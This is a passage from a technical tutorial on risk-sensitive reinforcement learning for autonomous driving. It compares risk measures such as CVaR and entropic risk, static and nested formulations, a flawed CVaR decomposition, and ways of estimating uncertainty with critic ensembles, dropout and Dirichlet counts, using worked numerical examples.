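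The uninformed agent's behaviour when all the other cars were invisible shows how reward rules shape caution. It braked 95% of the time and fell 110 metres behind the car ahead. It covered 46 metres in 7,415 steps, or about 3.1 metres every 500 steps, just above the minimum of 3. In effect, it had learned to drive as slowly as the rules allowed. It may have been able to recognise the fault without a signal, because every training episode included other cars and an empty view therefore suggested that something was wrong. On real roads, an empty view often means an empty road, so an agent with this habit would be badly over-cautious.

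### Slowing down by a fixed rule

A designer can also write the response to poor perception by hand. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) did this for a small racing car that follows a track marked by traffic cones. A neural network uses the camera image to classify the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. A separate planner chooses the speed, and the hand-written rule reduces it if the network's prediction is uncertain.

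The rule measures uncertainty by the entropy of the network's prediction. For seven classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the network puts all its probability on one class, to 2.8 bits, when it gives all seven equal probability. The car runs at the full requested speed while entropy is below 2.2. It slows to 90% of that speed above 2.2, 80% above 2.3 and 60% above 2.4, and at 2.6 the controller cuts the throttle entirely.

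These thresholds keep the car at full speed even at an entropy of 2.2 bits, which is equivalent to an even split between four or five of the seven classes. The rule then goes from full speed to no throttle within 0.4 bits, so a small change in the network's output probabilities could greatly change the car's behaviour.

On a normal track, the rule slowed the car mainly in the tighter or more ambiguous sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy often rose above 2.6, and the car slowed for long periods and repeatedly came close to stopping. Manchingal and colleagues report these speed changes but give no lap times or crash counts, so their results show that the rule works as designed, but not that it prevents accidents.

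A fixed rule has practical advantages over learned caution. An engineer can read it and change a threshold without retraining the agent. It also acts immediately, whereas the informed agent in the invisible-car experiment took some time to adjust when its perception changed. But the rule slows the agent when uncertainty is high, even if slowing down would not help. The informed agent learned to follow closely when only the car behind it was invisible, while a rule based on overall uncertainty would have slowed it down.

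Confident mistakes are a problem for both approaches. The racing car's network classified 75.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and some of its errors had low entropy. The rule would leave the car at full speed in those cases. A learned policy that relied on the same entropy signal would get no warning either, although it might learn from crashes in training that the signal is not always reliable.

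A hand-written rule that responds to hidden hazards is not necessarily better than always driving more slowly. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) added hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recorded traffic. In some tests, they could find no manoeuvre to avoid a collision once the hazard came into view, so a planner had to slow down beforehand. They compared three versions of a standard car-following rule: one that reacted only to visible traffic, one that always drove more slowly, and one that allowed for possible road users in hidden areas. They measured progress as the typical distance covered in four seconds with the hazard removed.

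| Hidden road user | Version of the rule | Collisions | Progress (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Visible traffic only | 100% | 41 |
| | Always slower | 12% | 24 |
| | Assumes hidden road users | 24% | 17 |
| Cyclist | Visible traffic only | 100% | 43 |
| | Always slower | 21% | 24 |
| | Assumes hidden road users | 33% | 21 |
| Vehicle | Visible traffic only | 100% | 63 |
| | Always slower | 11% | 37 |
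| | Assumes hidden road users | 16% | 49 |

With hidden vehicles, the third version was somewhat less safe but made much better progress. With pedestrians and cyclists, it did worse than uniformly slow driving on both safety and progress. Its idea was sensible, but a rule also has to slow the car at the right time and by the right amount.

Ma and colleagues also trained an existing neural-network planner to imitate demonstrations of successful avoidance, rather than using reinforcement learning. It collided in 24% of tests where it could still react in time, compared with 78% for a comparison planner given the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. When there was no hazard, the average distance it covered in eight seconds fell from 71 to 58 metres. Slower driving does not explain all of the improvement, because collisions still fell from 77% to 42% in the cases where it travelled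 at least as far as the comparison planner.

### Learning to use estimates of confidence

A real perception system can't signal its faults perfectly, but it can estimate its confidence. *ROSA-RL* (Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues, 2026) used such estimates to train an agent that advises a car on its speed as it approaches a roundabout. A prediction network estimates whether traffic will block the entry in each of the next five seconds. It detects 94% of blocked entries one second ahead, but only 55% five seconds ahead. Given how often the entry is blocked and how many false alarms there are, a prediction of "clear" is wrong about 1% of the time at one second and 8% at five. An agent that sees only "clear" has the same problem as the one with the unreliable sensor.

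The researchers used PPO to train one agent on yes-or-no predictions and another that also received the confidence of each prediction. They tested both on 100 approaches where a car without advice would have had to stop and 100 where it would not, in a traffic simulator called SUMO that reproduced recorded traffic. Results were consistent across five random seeds. The changes below are relative to driving without advice:

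| Measure | Yes-or-no predictions | Predictions with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, where a stop was otherwise needed | −52% | −80% |
| Waiting time, where a stop was otherwise needed | −69% | −90% |
| Travel time, where a stop was otherwise needed | −5.3% | −5.9% |
| Travel time, where no stop was needed | +2.5% | +7.5% |

Confidence estimates made the agent much better at avoiding stops, matching an agent that knew exactly when the entry would be blocked. But it drove more slowly when the way was clear, which matters because only 15% of the recorded approaches required a stop. If the results are weighted by that share and differences in trip length are ignored, the agent with confidence estimates would increase overall travel time by about 5%, compared with about 1% for the other agent. Schlamp and colleagues use fewer stops as an indirect sign of safety, and the reward has no explicit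 crash penalty, so the experiment is better evidence about smooth driving than about avoiding harm.

Another option is to change what the critic learns as well as what the agent observes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict what each nearby human driver will do next and measure the entropy of the prediction, giving closer cars more weight. They then train the critic using the worst set of probabilities within a certain distance of the predicted ones, and allow a greater distance when the entropy is higher.

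For example, suppose only one other car is nearby, with a predicted 98% chance of staying in its lane, which gives a return of 10, and a 2% chance of cutting in, which gives −90. The entropy of this prediction, using natural logarithms, is about 0.1. The formula allows the probability of cutting in to rise to about 12%, which reduces the value of driving fast from 8 to about −2. This is a large adjustment for an already quite confident prediction. In practice the adjustment may be smaller, since the method searches for the worst case by sampling and may not find it.

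When Cheng and colleagues removed this adjustment and kept the predictions, the cars remained fast, but fewer reached their destination safely and the ride became less smooth. With the adjustment, their method completed every episode in the main tests on two-, three- and four-lane roads. In aggressive traffic, where other drivers were harder to predict, it took 20.9 steps to finish a journey, compared with 18.2 for a standard learning method, but accelerated much more smoothly.

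An agent can also act to reduce its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Perception for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Vath gave a PPO agent in a simulated 3D world the confidence scores of an object detector, adjusted to better match how often the detector was right. The agent succeeded in 56% of its attempts, compared with 33% for an agent without the scores. It also learned to approach obstacles that the detector was unsure about to identify them. A rule that stops a car whenever uncertainty is high would prevent this, because a stationary car keeps the same poor view.

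## Choosing a measure of risk

An agent may know exactly how likely a crash is and still need a way to weigh it against a quicker journey. A risk measure does this by turning the spread of possible returns into a single score, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. The risk-neutral score is the average return. Other measures give bad outcomes more weight, but they differ enough that two agents with "risk-averse" objectives can drive the same road at different speeds. The designer must also decide whether to apply the measure to the whole journey or to each step, and a popular method for applying it to whole journeys turned out to be wrong.

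### Scoring a fast drive

In the choice between two speeds, driving fast returns −90 in the 2% of journeys that end in a crash and 10 in the rest. Driving slowly always returns 7, so it scores 7 on every measure below. The agent drives fast only if doing so scores more than 7.

| Measure | Setting | Score for driving fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 8 | Fast |
| Mean-variance | κ = 0.005 | 7.02 | Fast |
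| | κ = 0.01 | 6.04 | Slow |
| Entropic | β = 0.005 | 7.42 | Fast |
| | β = 0.01 | 6.62 | Slow |
| Value at risk | worst 5% | 10 | Fast |
| | worst 1% | −90 | Slow |
| CVaR | worst 5% | −30 | Slow |
| Distortion measure | half average, half CVaR at 5% | −11 | Slow |
| Worst case | none | −90 | Slow |

The mean-variance measure subtracts a penalty for spread from the average return:

E[G] − κ Var[G]

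Here G is the return and κ sets the size of the penalty. Driving fast has a variance of 196, so the agent slows down once κ exceeds about 0.005. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that this measure is still preferred in manufacturing, where people want one setting that relates directly to how much a process varies. Its flaw is that it penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes two robot controllers that face the same four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs vary more. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.44. Lower scores are preferred, so the robot picks the second controller even though it is worse.

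The entropic measure is

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]

The entropic risk measure is the certain return that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's utility function rates as highly as the gamble, with the sign of β reversed. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) notes that the measure approaches the average as β approaches 0, and that a positive β makes the agent risk-averse. For small β it is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance, but it never gives a higher value to an option that is worse in every case. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) recommends it because it reflects the whole shape of the distribution and is easier than CVaR to optimise over a series of decisions.

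The exponential makes this measure very sensitive to large losses. If a crash scored −990 instead of −90, the average for driving fast would fall from 8 to −10, but the entropic score at β = 0.01 would fall from 6.6 to about −599. The coefficient β is also hard to interpret, and its effect depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling β or, in the mean-variance measure, doubling κ. A designer who rescales the rewards to help training can therefore change the agent's caution by accident.

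Value at risk is the return at the edge of the worst outcomes. For a risk level α,

VaR(α) = the largest z for which P(G < z) ≤ α

At a level of 5%, driving fast scores +10, because only 2% of outcomes are crashes and the cut-off lies beyond them. It would still score +10 even if a crash were a thousand times worse. At a level of 1%, the score drops to −90. Majumdar and Pavone point out that limiting value at risk amounts to limiting the probability of a bad event. This suits yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not outcomes that vary in severity.

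Adding up the values at risk of separate gambles can also understate their combined risk. Three separate fast journeys each have a 5th percentile of +10, which adds up to 30. But at least one of the three ends in a crash 5.9% of the time, so the 5th percentile of their total is −70.

Conditional value at risk avoids both problems by averaging over the worst outcomes:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

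The worst 5% of fast journeys consists of the 2% that crash and another 3% that do not, so their average is (0.02 × (−90) + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −30. As α rises to 100%, CVaR becomes the ordinary average, and as α falls towards 0, it becomes the worst case. CVaR is popular partly because it is widely used in finance. Majumdar and Pavone recount that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks to assess market risk with CVaR instead of value at risk. Conventions for stating the risk level vary between fields. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write a risk level of 10% as 0.9.

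For a crash probability p no larger than α, driving fast has a CVaR of 10 − 100p/α. This equals 7 when

p = 0.03α

At a risk level of 5%, the break-even crash probability is therefore 0.15%, or 1 in 667. A risk-neutral agent would have the same threshold if a crash scored −1,990. So when there are only two outcomes, choosing a risk level is another way of setting the crash penalty. The two differ when there are many outcomes, because a penalty applies to one kind of event while CVaR gives extra weight to all the worst outcomes, which can include long delays or near misses.

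CVaR can also be the same for two options with very different risks. Suppose a road is so icy that driving fast leads to a crash on 50% of journeys and driving slowly on 6%. The worst 5% of journeys are all crashes at either speed, so both options have a CVaR of −90 and the agent has no reason to slow down.

A distortion measure, also known as a spectral risk measure, can fix this by mixing CVaRs at several levels:

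w₁ CVaR(α₁) + w₂ CVaR(α₂) + …

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. (There is also a continuous version with an integral in place of the sum.) The simplest mixture, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists as mean-CVaR, combines the average with the CVaR at one level. With equal weights and a level of 5%, driving fast on the original road scores −11. On the icy road, the average breaks the tie in favour of driving slowly.

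Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use only distortion measures, because only these meet six conditions for assessing risk sensibly. One condition is that an option with lower costs in every situation must not count as riskier, which mean-variance violates. Another is that the combined risk of two costs must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, which value at risk violates. They admit that the second condition is hard to interpret in low-level control. A humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do the two tasks separately, so there are no separate risks to compare. The six conditions also don't determine which mixture to use, and a designer may find several weights harder to justify than a single risk level.

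The worst-case measure is the lowest possible return. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls it arguably the most risk-averse measure, since nothing else about the distribution affects it. Driving fast scores −90 even if the probability of a crash is one in a billion. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

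Direct comparisons between measures are uncommon. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares several in one learning method that trains on a fixed set of recorded data. In a simulated maze with teleporters, the success rate was 38% with the average, 40% with the Wang distortion measure, 44% with the entropic measure and 54% with CVaR. The CVaR result was uncertain (plus or minus 16 points over five random seeds), and the paper's own measure did better. Success in a maze is also a poor guide to how often an agent would cause harm, so these figures shouldn't decide which measure a car uses.

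### Whole journeys and single steps

A journey involves many rewards, and a designer can apply a risk measure to their total or to each step in turn. A static measure scores the total. A nested measure starts from the last step and works backwards, scoring each step's reward plus the score of everything after it:

ρ(R₁ + ρ(R₂ + ρ(R₃ + …)))

where ρ is the risk measure and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards. Many papers call this "dynamic" risk, although *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that not all dynamic measures are nested.

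Static and nested CVaR can differ even for two fair coin flips that each pay 0 or 1. The total is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. At a risk level of 50%, static CVaR is the average of the worst half of these totals. That half is split equally between 0s and 1s, so the static CVaR is 0.5. Nested CVaR takes the flips one at a time, starting with the second. The worst half of the second flip's outcomes pays 0, which adds nothing to the first flip. The worst half of the first flip's outcomes also pays 0, so the nested CVaR is 0.

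The gap grows with the number of steps. For ten flips, the worst half of the totals averages about 3.8, while the nested score is still 0. The nested score equals the total from ten bad flips in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. An agent that decides ten times a second takes that many steps every second, so a nested risk level that seems moderate can produce extreme caution.

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) constructed a problem in which a nested agent with a risk level of 10% accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 5. The larger loss follows only after several unlucky events in a row, each with a probability of about 10%, so its overall probability is about 1 in 10,000. But the agent evaluates each step by the worst tenth of outcomes, and each unlucky event fills that tenth, so the agent treats the loss of 5 as if it were certain.

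### Plans that an agent abandons

The advantage of nested measures is that they are consistent over time. An agent using static CVaR can make a plan and later prefer to do something else.

Another of Gagne and Dayan's problems can be put in terms of driving. A journey goes smoothly 90% of the time and returns 2. The other 10% of the time, the car reaches a difficult junction, where it can either stop for a return of 0 or take a gamble that returns 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10% probability. The risk level is 10%.

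Before setting off, the agent counts every journey that reaches the junction as part of its worst tenth. These journeys average 0 if it plans to stop and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 if it plans to gamble, so it plans to gamble. When it reaches the junction, it looks at the worst tenth of what can happen from there, which is −2 for the gamble and 0 for stopping, so it stops.

An agent can keep to its original plan if it changes its risk level along the way. At the junction, the level would have to rise from 10% to 100%, because every outcome there was already part of the worst tenth. At 100%, the agent acts on the plain average. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that varying the level in this way makes static CVaR consistent, but that the right levels are not easy to work out.

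Gagne and Dayan compared three kinds of agent on a grid with a lava pit along the bottom. The reward was 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. Each move could slip downwards, and moves to the right were twice as likely to slip. With a risk level of 18%, an agent committed to its original plan kept heading right even on the row just above the lava. An agent that applied the same level again in every state set off to the right but turned back after slipping. A nested agent went left from the start.

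The committed agent does best on the measure the designer chose, but it acts boldly after bad luck, which could be alarming in a car. If it had started on the bottom row with the same risk level, it would have gone left. The agent that applies one risk level afresh behaves more naturally and is also the easiest to implement with a distributional critic, which predicts the whole spread of returns. However, Moghimi and Ku (2025) warn in *Beyond CVaR* that such an agent optimises neither the static nor the nested measure. Its designer can't say precisely what the stated risk level means for complete journeys.

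The entropic measure largely avoids this conflict. Without discounting, it gives the same score whether the designer applies it to the total or step by step. With discounting, the two scores agree if the designer multiplies β by the discount factor at every step.

Static CVaR has a further complication, which is that the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already collected. Suppose that the first half of a trip returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on traffic. For the second half, the agent chooses between a reliable road worth 4 and an unpredictable one worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. At a risk level of 75%, the four possible policies score as follows:

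| After a return of 0 | After a return of 10 | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 7.3 |
| Unpredictable | Reliable | 8.0 |
| Reliable | Unpredictable | 6.0 |
| Unpredictable | Unpredictable | 6.7 |

The best policy takes the unpredictable road only after a bad first half. The roads ahead are identical whether or not the first half was bad, so an agent that sees only its present surroundings can't follow this policy and can score at most 7.3. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which plans routes for planetary rovers, also notes that CVaR policies generally depend on history because CVaR applies to the cumulative cost.

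### Risk aversion as protection against wrong probabilities

There is a second way to calculate CVaR, which gives the same number but a different reason for using it. Imagine an opponent who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and who tries to make the average as low as possible. At a risk level of 5% the limit is a factor of 20, so the opponent raises the chance of a crash from 2% to 40%. The average return of driving fast is then

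0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−90) = −30

which is exactly its CVaR. A designer who maximises CVaR at 5% is therefore also maximising the average return under the worst error in the probabilities, up to a factor of 20. At a level of 50%, CVaR allows the estimate of 2% to double and gives driving fast a score of 6, the same as the robust approach did for crash probabilities of up to 4%.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this result to a series of decisions. The opponent may multiply the probabilities by different factors at every step, but the product of these factors over a whole sequence can't exceed 1/α. Large errors at one step therefore leave less room for errors at others. In the nested version, the opponent can use the full factor of 1/α at every step. In the coin example, the static limit allows the chance of two bad flips to rise from a quarter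 to a half, while the nested limit lets it rise to 1. With a nested risk level of 5%, the opponent can multiply the probability of a ten-step sequence by up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

A designer can therefore choose the risk level according to how wrong the simulator's probabilities might be. If a simulator might understate the chance of a crash by a factor of ten, a static risk level of 10% covers that error. But multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero, so if pedestrians never step into the road in the simulator, CVaR offers no protection against those who do, whatever the risk level.

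Other measures correspond to other limits on the opponent. Majumdar and Pavone explain that any measure meeting four of their six conditions, called a coherent measure, equals the average under the worst distribution in some fixed set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) accordingly treats risk-averse decision problems as related to robust ones. The size of the set greatly affects the score. Entropic value at risk, a coherent measure based on the entropic one, limits the total change in the distribution instead of the factor by which each outcome's probability can rise. At a level of 5%, it lets the opponent raise the chance of a crash from 2% to about 87%, and driving fast scores about −77. The same measures can apply to an agent's beliefs about which model of the world is right, as in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

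### A decomposition that gives the wrong answer

Most reinforcement learning methods work backwards from the end of a task, finding the best action in each state from the values of the states that follow. Static CVaR doesn't fit this scheme directly, because the agent's plans can be inconsistent. Chow and colleagues proposed a way round the problem that uses the opponent's alterations. They built on an existing theorem that splits the CVaR of a policy into CVaRs from each possible next state s:

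CVaR(α) = min over ξ of Σ P(s) ξ(s) CVaR(αξ(s), from s)

Here P(s) is the probability of reaching s, and ξ(s) is the factor by which the opponent multiplies it. The risk level in each new state s is αξ(s). In the junction example, the opponent multiplies the 10% chance of reaching the junction by 10, so the risk level there correctly becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action for every combination of state and running risk level. This seemed convenient because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated reward can take a much wider range of values, and because one calculation would give the best policy for every starting risk level. Many later papers adopted the method.

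*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a decomposition can fail even in a one-step problem. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the risk level is 50%. In one state it always receives 10. In the other it can choose a safe action that returns 0, or a risky action that returns 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%.

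With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes is all 0s, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half contains the −50s, which make up 20% of all outcomes, and enough 10s to fill the other 30%. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error arises because the decomposition reverses the order of events. In reality, the agent must commit to a policy before the opponent alters the probabilities, but in the decomposition the opponent moves first and the agent then picks the best reply. If the opponent gives the state with the choice a weight of 60%, both actions score 4. At any other weight the agent can score more than 4, by taking the risky action if the weight is higher or the safe action if it is lower. So the opponent can't push the score below 4, even though it could push either fixed policy down to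 0 or lower. Dividing the risk levels more finely does not fix the error. The original theorem is still correct for scoring a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues proved that a similar decomposition of value at risk works for finding the best policy.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explained the failure in terms of the running risk level. In their version of the problem, the method returns a policy that acts safely in the state with the choice if the risk level there is 50% or less, and takes a risk if it is higher. The method sets the level to 50%, so the agent acts safely. But the worst half of outcomes then all come from the safe action, so the correct level in that state is 100%. At that level the policy would have taken the risk, so no single risk level is consistent with both the policy's action and its true worst outcomes.

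They call the resulting error the evaluation gap and prove that the method's score is never lower than the policy's true CVaR. Overestimating CVaR is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a designer who trusts the score may think that an agent is safer than it is.

Godbout and Durand also proved that a single policy can't always be optimal for every risk level. In their example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with the same running level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the running level always takes the same action there, so it must be wrong for at least two of the starting levels, whatever algorithm is used to find it.

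### Training for one stated level

Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level they care about. Methods that keep track of accumulated reward are a sound way to do this, and Hau and colleagues confirm that the flaw does not affect them. They use a third formula for CVaR:

CVaR(α) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }

The number b acts as a target, and the agent loses points only for returns that fall short of it. For any fixed b, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as long as the agent's observation includes the reward collected so far and, if there is discounting, the current discount factor. In the two-part trip, the right target is 14. An agent that has collected nothing will fall short on the reliable road, so it takes the unpredictable road for its higher average. An agent that already has 10 is certain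 to reach 14 on the reliable road.

The designer still has to find the right target. Moghimi and Ku train a policy for the current target, use the returns that the critic predicts for that policy to set a new target, and repeat. Their method also handles mixtures of CVaRs, which require several targets. They prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee the best possible policy for a mixture. Other methods adjust the policy directly to improve its worst episodes.

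For most driving agents, a mixture of the average and static CVaR is a sensible starting point. It has a clear meaning for complete journeys, and it rewards the agent for improvements outside the worst fraction of journeys. The entropic measure is a reasonable alternative if consistency over time matters more than a setting that passengers and regulators can understand. A nested measure needs a much milder risk level at each step than the designer wants for the whole journey.

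The designer should set the crash penalty before the risk level. With a crash scored at −90, using pure CVaR to limit crashes to 1 in 10,000 fast journeys would need a risk level of about 0.3%, so the agent would learn from only one training episode in 300. With a crash scored at −990, a risk level of about 3% would have the same effect, and the agent would learn from ten times as many episodes. Whatever the training method reports, the designer can check the result by running the finished policy on many complete journeys and averaging the worst scores.

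## Estimating how uncertain the agent is

A risk measure is computed from a distribution of returns, which a learning agent has to estimate from experience. A distributional critic does this by predicting how returns vary from one journey to the next. That prediction may be wrong, especially for roads the agent has rarely driven, so the agent also needs to estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Most methods do this by measuring the disagreement between several networks. The same networks can produce very different amounts of caution, depending on how the agent uses their disagreement to make a decision.

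### Learning the spread of returns

A distributional critic learns by the same kind of update as Q-learning and SARSA, but it predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of their average. It takes the distribution it predicts from the new state, multiplies each possible return by γ and adds the reward r. The result must then be represented by the fixed set of numbers that the network outputs.

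Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a fixed list of possible returns, called atoms, and trained the network to give each one a probability. Suppose the atoms run from −90 to 10 in steps of 10, and the critic predicts a return of 10 from the new state with probability 98% and −90 with probability 2%. If the step's reward is −2 and there is no discounting, the returns shift to 8 and −92, which are not on the list. Since 8 is four fifths of the way from 0 to 10, the method moves 80% of its probability to 10 and 20% to 0. It counts −92 as −90, the lowest value available. The training target is 78.4% at 10, 19.6% at 0 and 2% at −90, and the network learns to match it as a classifier learns to match labels.

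The lowest and highest atoms matter for a cautious agent. If the designer changes the score for a crash to −990 but leaves the lowest atom at −90, the critic will still count a crash as −90, and no risk measure applied to its output can correct this.

The second approach fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. In Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, the network outputs N returns, each with a probability of 1/N. The i-th output estimates a quantile, which is the return that a fraction τ = (2i − 1)/(2N) of outcomes fall below. If the output is θ and the outcome is z, the quantile loss is

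τ(z − θ) if z is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if z is below θ

For τ = 10%, the loss is 0.9 if the output θ is one point too high and 0.1 if it is one point too low. Each outcome above θ moves it up slightly, and each outcome below moves it down nine times as far. These updates balance when 10% of outcomes fall below θ. The agent can learn before a journey ends by using r plus γ times each of the N returns predicted from the new state as outcomes.

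The number of outputs limits how rare an event the critic can represent. For driving fast, with its 2% chance of a crash, perfectly trained critics would give these results:

| Outputs | Outputs at −90 | Implied crash probability | Average | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 32 | 1 | 3.1% | 6.9 | −52.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 8 | −30 |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 8 | −30 |

With 20 outputs, the lowest one estimates the 2.5% quantile, so crashes disappear from the estimate. With 32, even a risk-neutral agent would drive slowly because of the rounding. Dabney and colleagues used 32 outputs in a small grid world and 200 for Atari games. Representing a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 would take more than 5,000 outputs.

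A distributional critic alone doesn't make an agent cautious. The agents in both papers still chose the action with the highest average return. The researchers wanted better Atari scores, and the median across 57 games rose from 79% of the human level with an ordinary critic to 178% with atoms and 211% with quantiles.

### Chance and ignorance

Bellemare and colleagues stress that their distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin. A distributional critic gives each side a probability of one half after one head and one tail, and also after a hundred of each. The extra flips, however, reduce uncertainty about the coin's bias. If all biases are equally likely at first, the standard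 deviation of the estimated chance of heads falls from 0.22 to 0.035.

In unfamiliar situations, the spread of a critic's quantiles does not even measure randomness in outcomes reliably. The agent has no data there to fit the quantiles, so they may be arbitrarily far apart or close together. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) prove in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of one critic's quantiles is a biased estimate of outcome uncertainty when the agent is still unsure of the right network weights.

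### Estimators of model uncertainty

The most common method is to train an ensemble of critics from different random starting weights and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The predictions become similar in familiar situations because the critics fit the same data, but they can differ elsewhere. However, networks of the same design may also extrapolate in the same way and produce the same wrong prediction. Charpentier and colleagues point out that a finite ensemble does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs.

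Bootstrapping makes the networks more diverse by giving each one a different random sample of the data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, by Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), reduces the computation by using one shared network with ten output branches. This runs only about 20% slower than a single critic, but the shared part makes the branches more alike. In the paper's Atari experiments, training every branch on all the data worked just as well as giving each branch a different sample. The remaining diversity came from the random starting weights and from each branch learning from its own predictions.

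If an agent has never crashed, resampling its data can't add a crash, so every network may predict a safe journey everywhere. The 2018 paper on random priors describes an equivalent problem with rewards, where an ensemble may learn to predict zero in every state if the agent has never received a reward.

Its remedy is to add a fixed random network, called a prior, to each member of the ensemble. Training adjusts only the member's trainable part, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Suppose that a familiar road has a return of 8 and that the priors of two members output 3 and −4 there. The trainable parts learn to output 5 and 12, so both sums are 8. On an unfamiliar road, the priors might output −6 and 9. If the trainable parts still output about 5 and 12, the members disagree, predicting about −1 and 21. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method matches exact Bayesian inference.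 With neural networks, the disagreement depends on how large the designer makes the priors.

Each critic in the ensemble should also learn from its own predictions. Suppose a slip road leads only to an unfamiliar junction. If all the critics train on their average prediction for the junction, they will agree about the slip road, and the agent will get no warning until it reaches the junction. If each critic trains on its own prediction, they will also disagree about the slip road, which warns the agent while it can still take another route. The two networks that Clements and colleagues use to measure uncertainty share their targets, so they capture only uncertainty about the next step, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

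Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units on each pass, and the spread of predictions over many passes is the uncertainty estimate. But the random-priors paper proves that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change this spread, so dropout gives the same uncertainty after one observation as after a thousand identical ones. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), on electricity networks, describes dropout as varying around a single solution, whereas an ensemble covers several. The paper combines dropout with an ensemble, so five critics with ten dropout patterns each would give 50 predicted distributions.

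When there are only a few states, an agent can estimate its uncertainty by counting outcomes. A Dirichlet distribution describes beliefs about the probabilities of several outcomes with one number for each, equal to a starting value plus the number of times that outcome has occurred. If crashes and safe journeys both start at 1, then after 98 safe journeys and 2 crashes the estimated crash probability is 3/102, or 2.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. After 9,800 safe journeys and 200 crashes, the estimate is 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used Dirichlet distributions in this way for a short chain of states.

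Counting fails with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Some methods estimate how often an agent has met something similar, but rarity doesn't necessarily make the return uncertain. For example, a purple lorry is rare but makes little difference to a journey. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, found a similar mismatch in a simulated world where crossing one edge sends the agent back to the opposite side. Model uncertainty was highest near that edge because the motion was harder to learn there, even though data was scarcer in other areas.

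| Estimator | Cost compared with one critic | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Training and running costs multiply by the number of networks | Networks share the same error |
| Bootstrapped branches | Small | Branches are too alike, and none predicts an event missing from the data |
| Ensemble with random priors | As for an ensemble, plus one untrained network to run per member | Disagreement depends on the size of the priors |
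| Dropout | One network to train, but many passes per estimate | Spread does not shrink with repeated data |
| Dirichlet counts | Little computation, but an entry for every state, action and outcome | Experience in one state says nothing about another |

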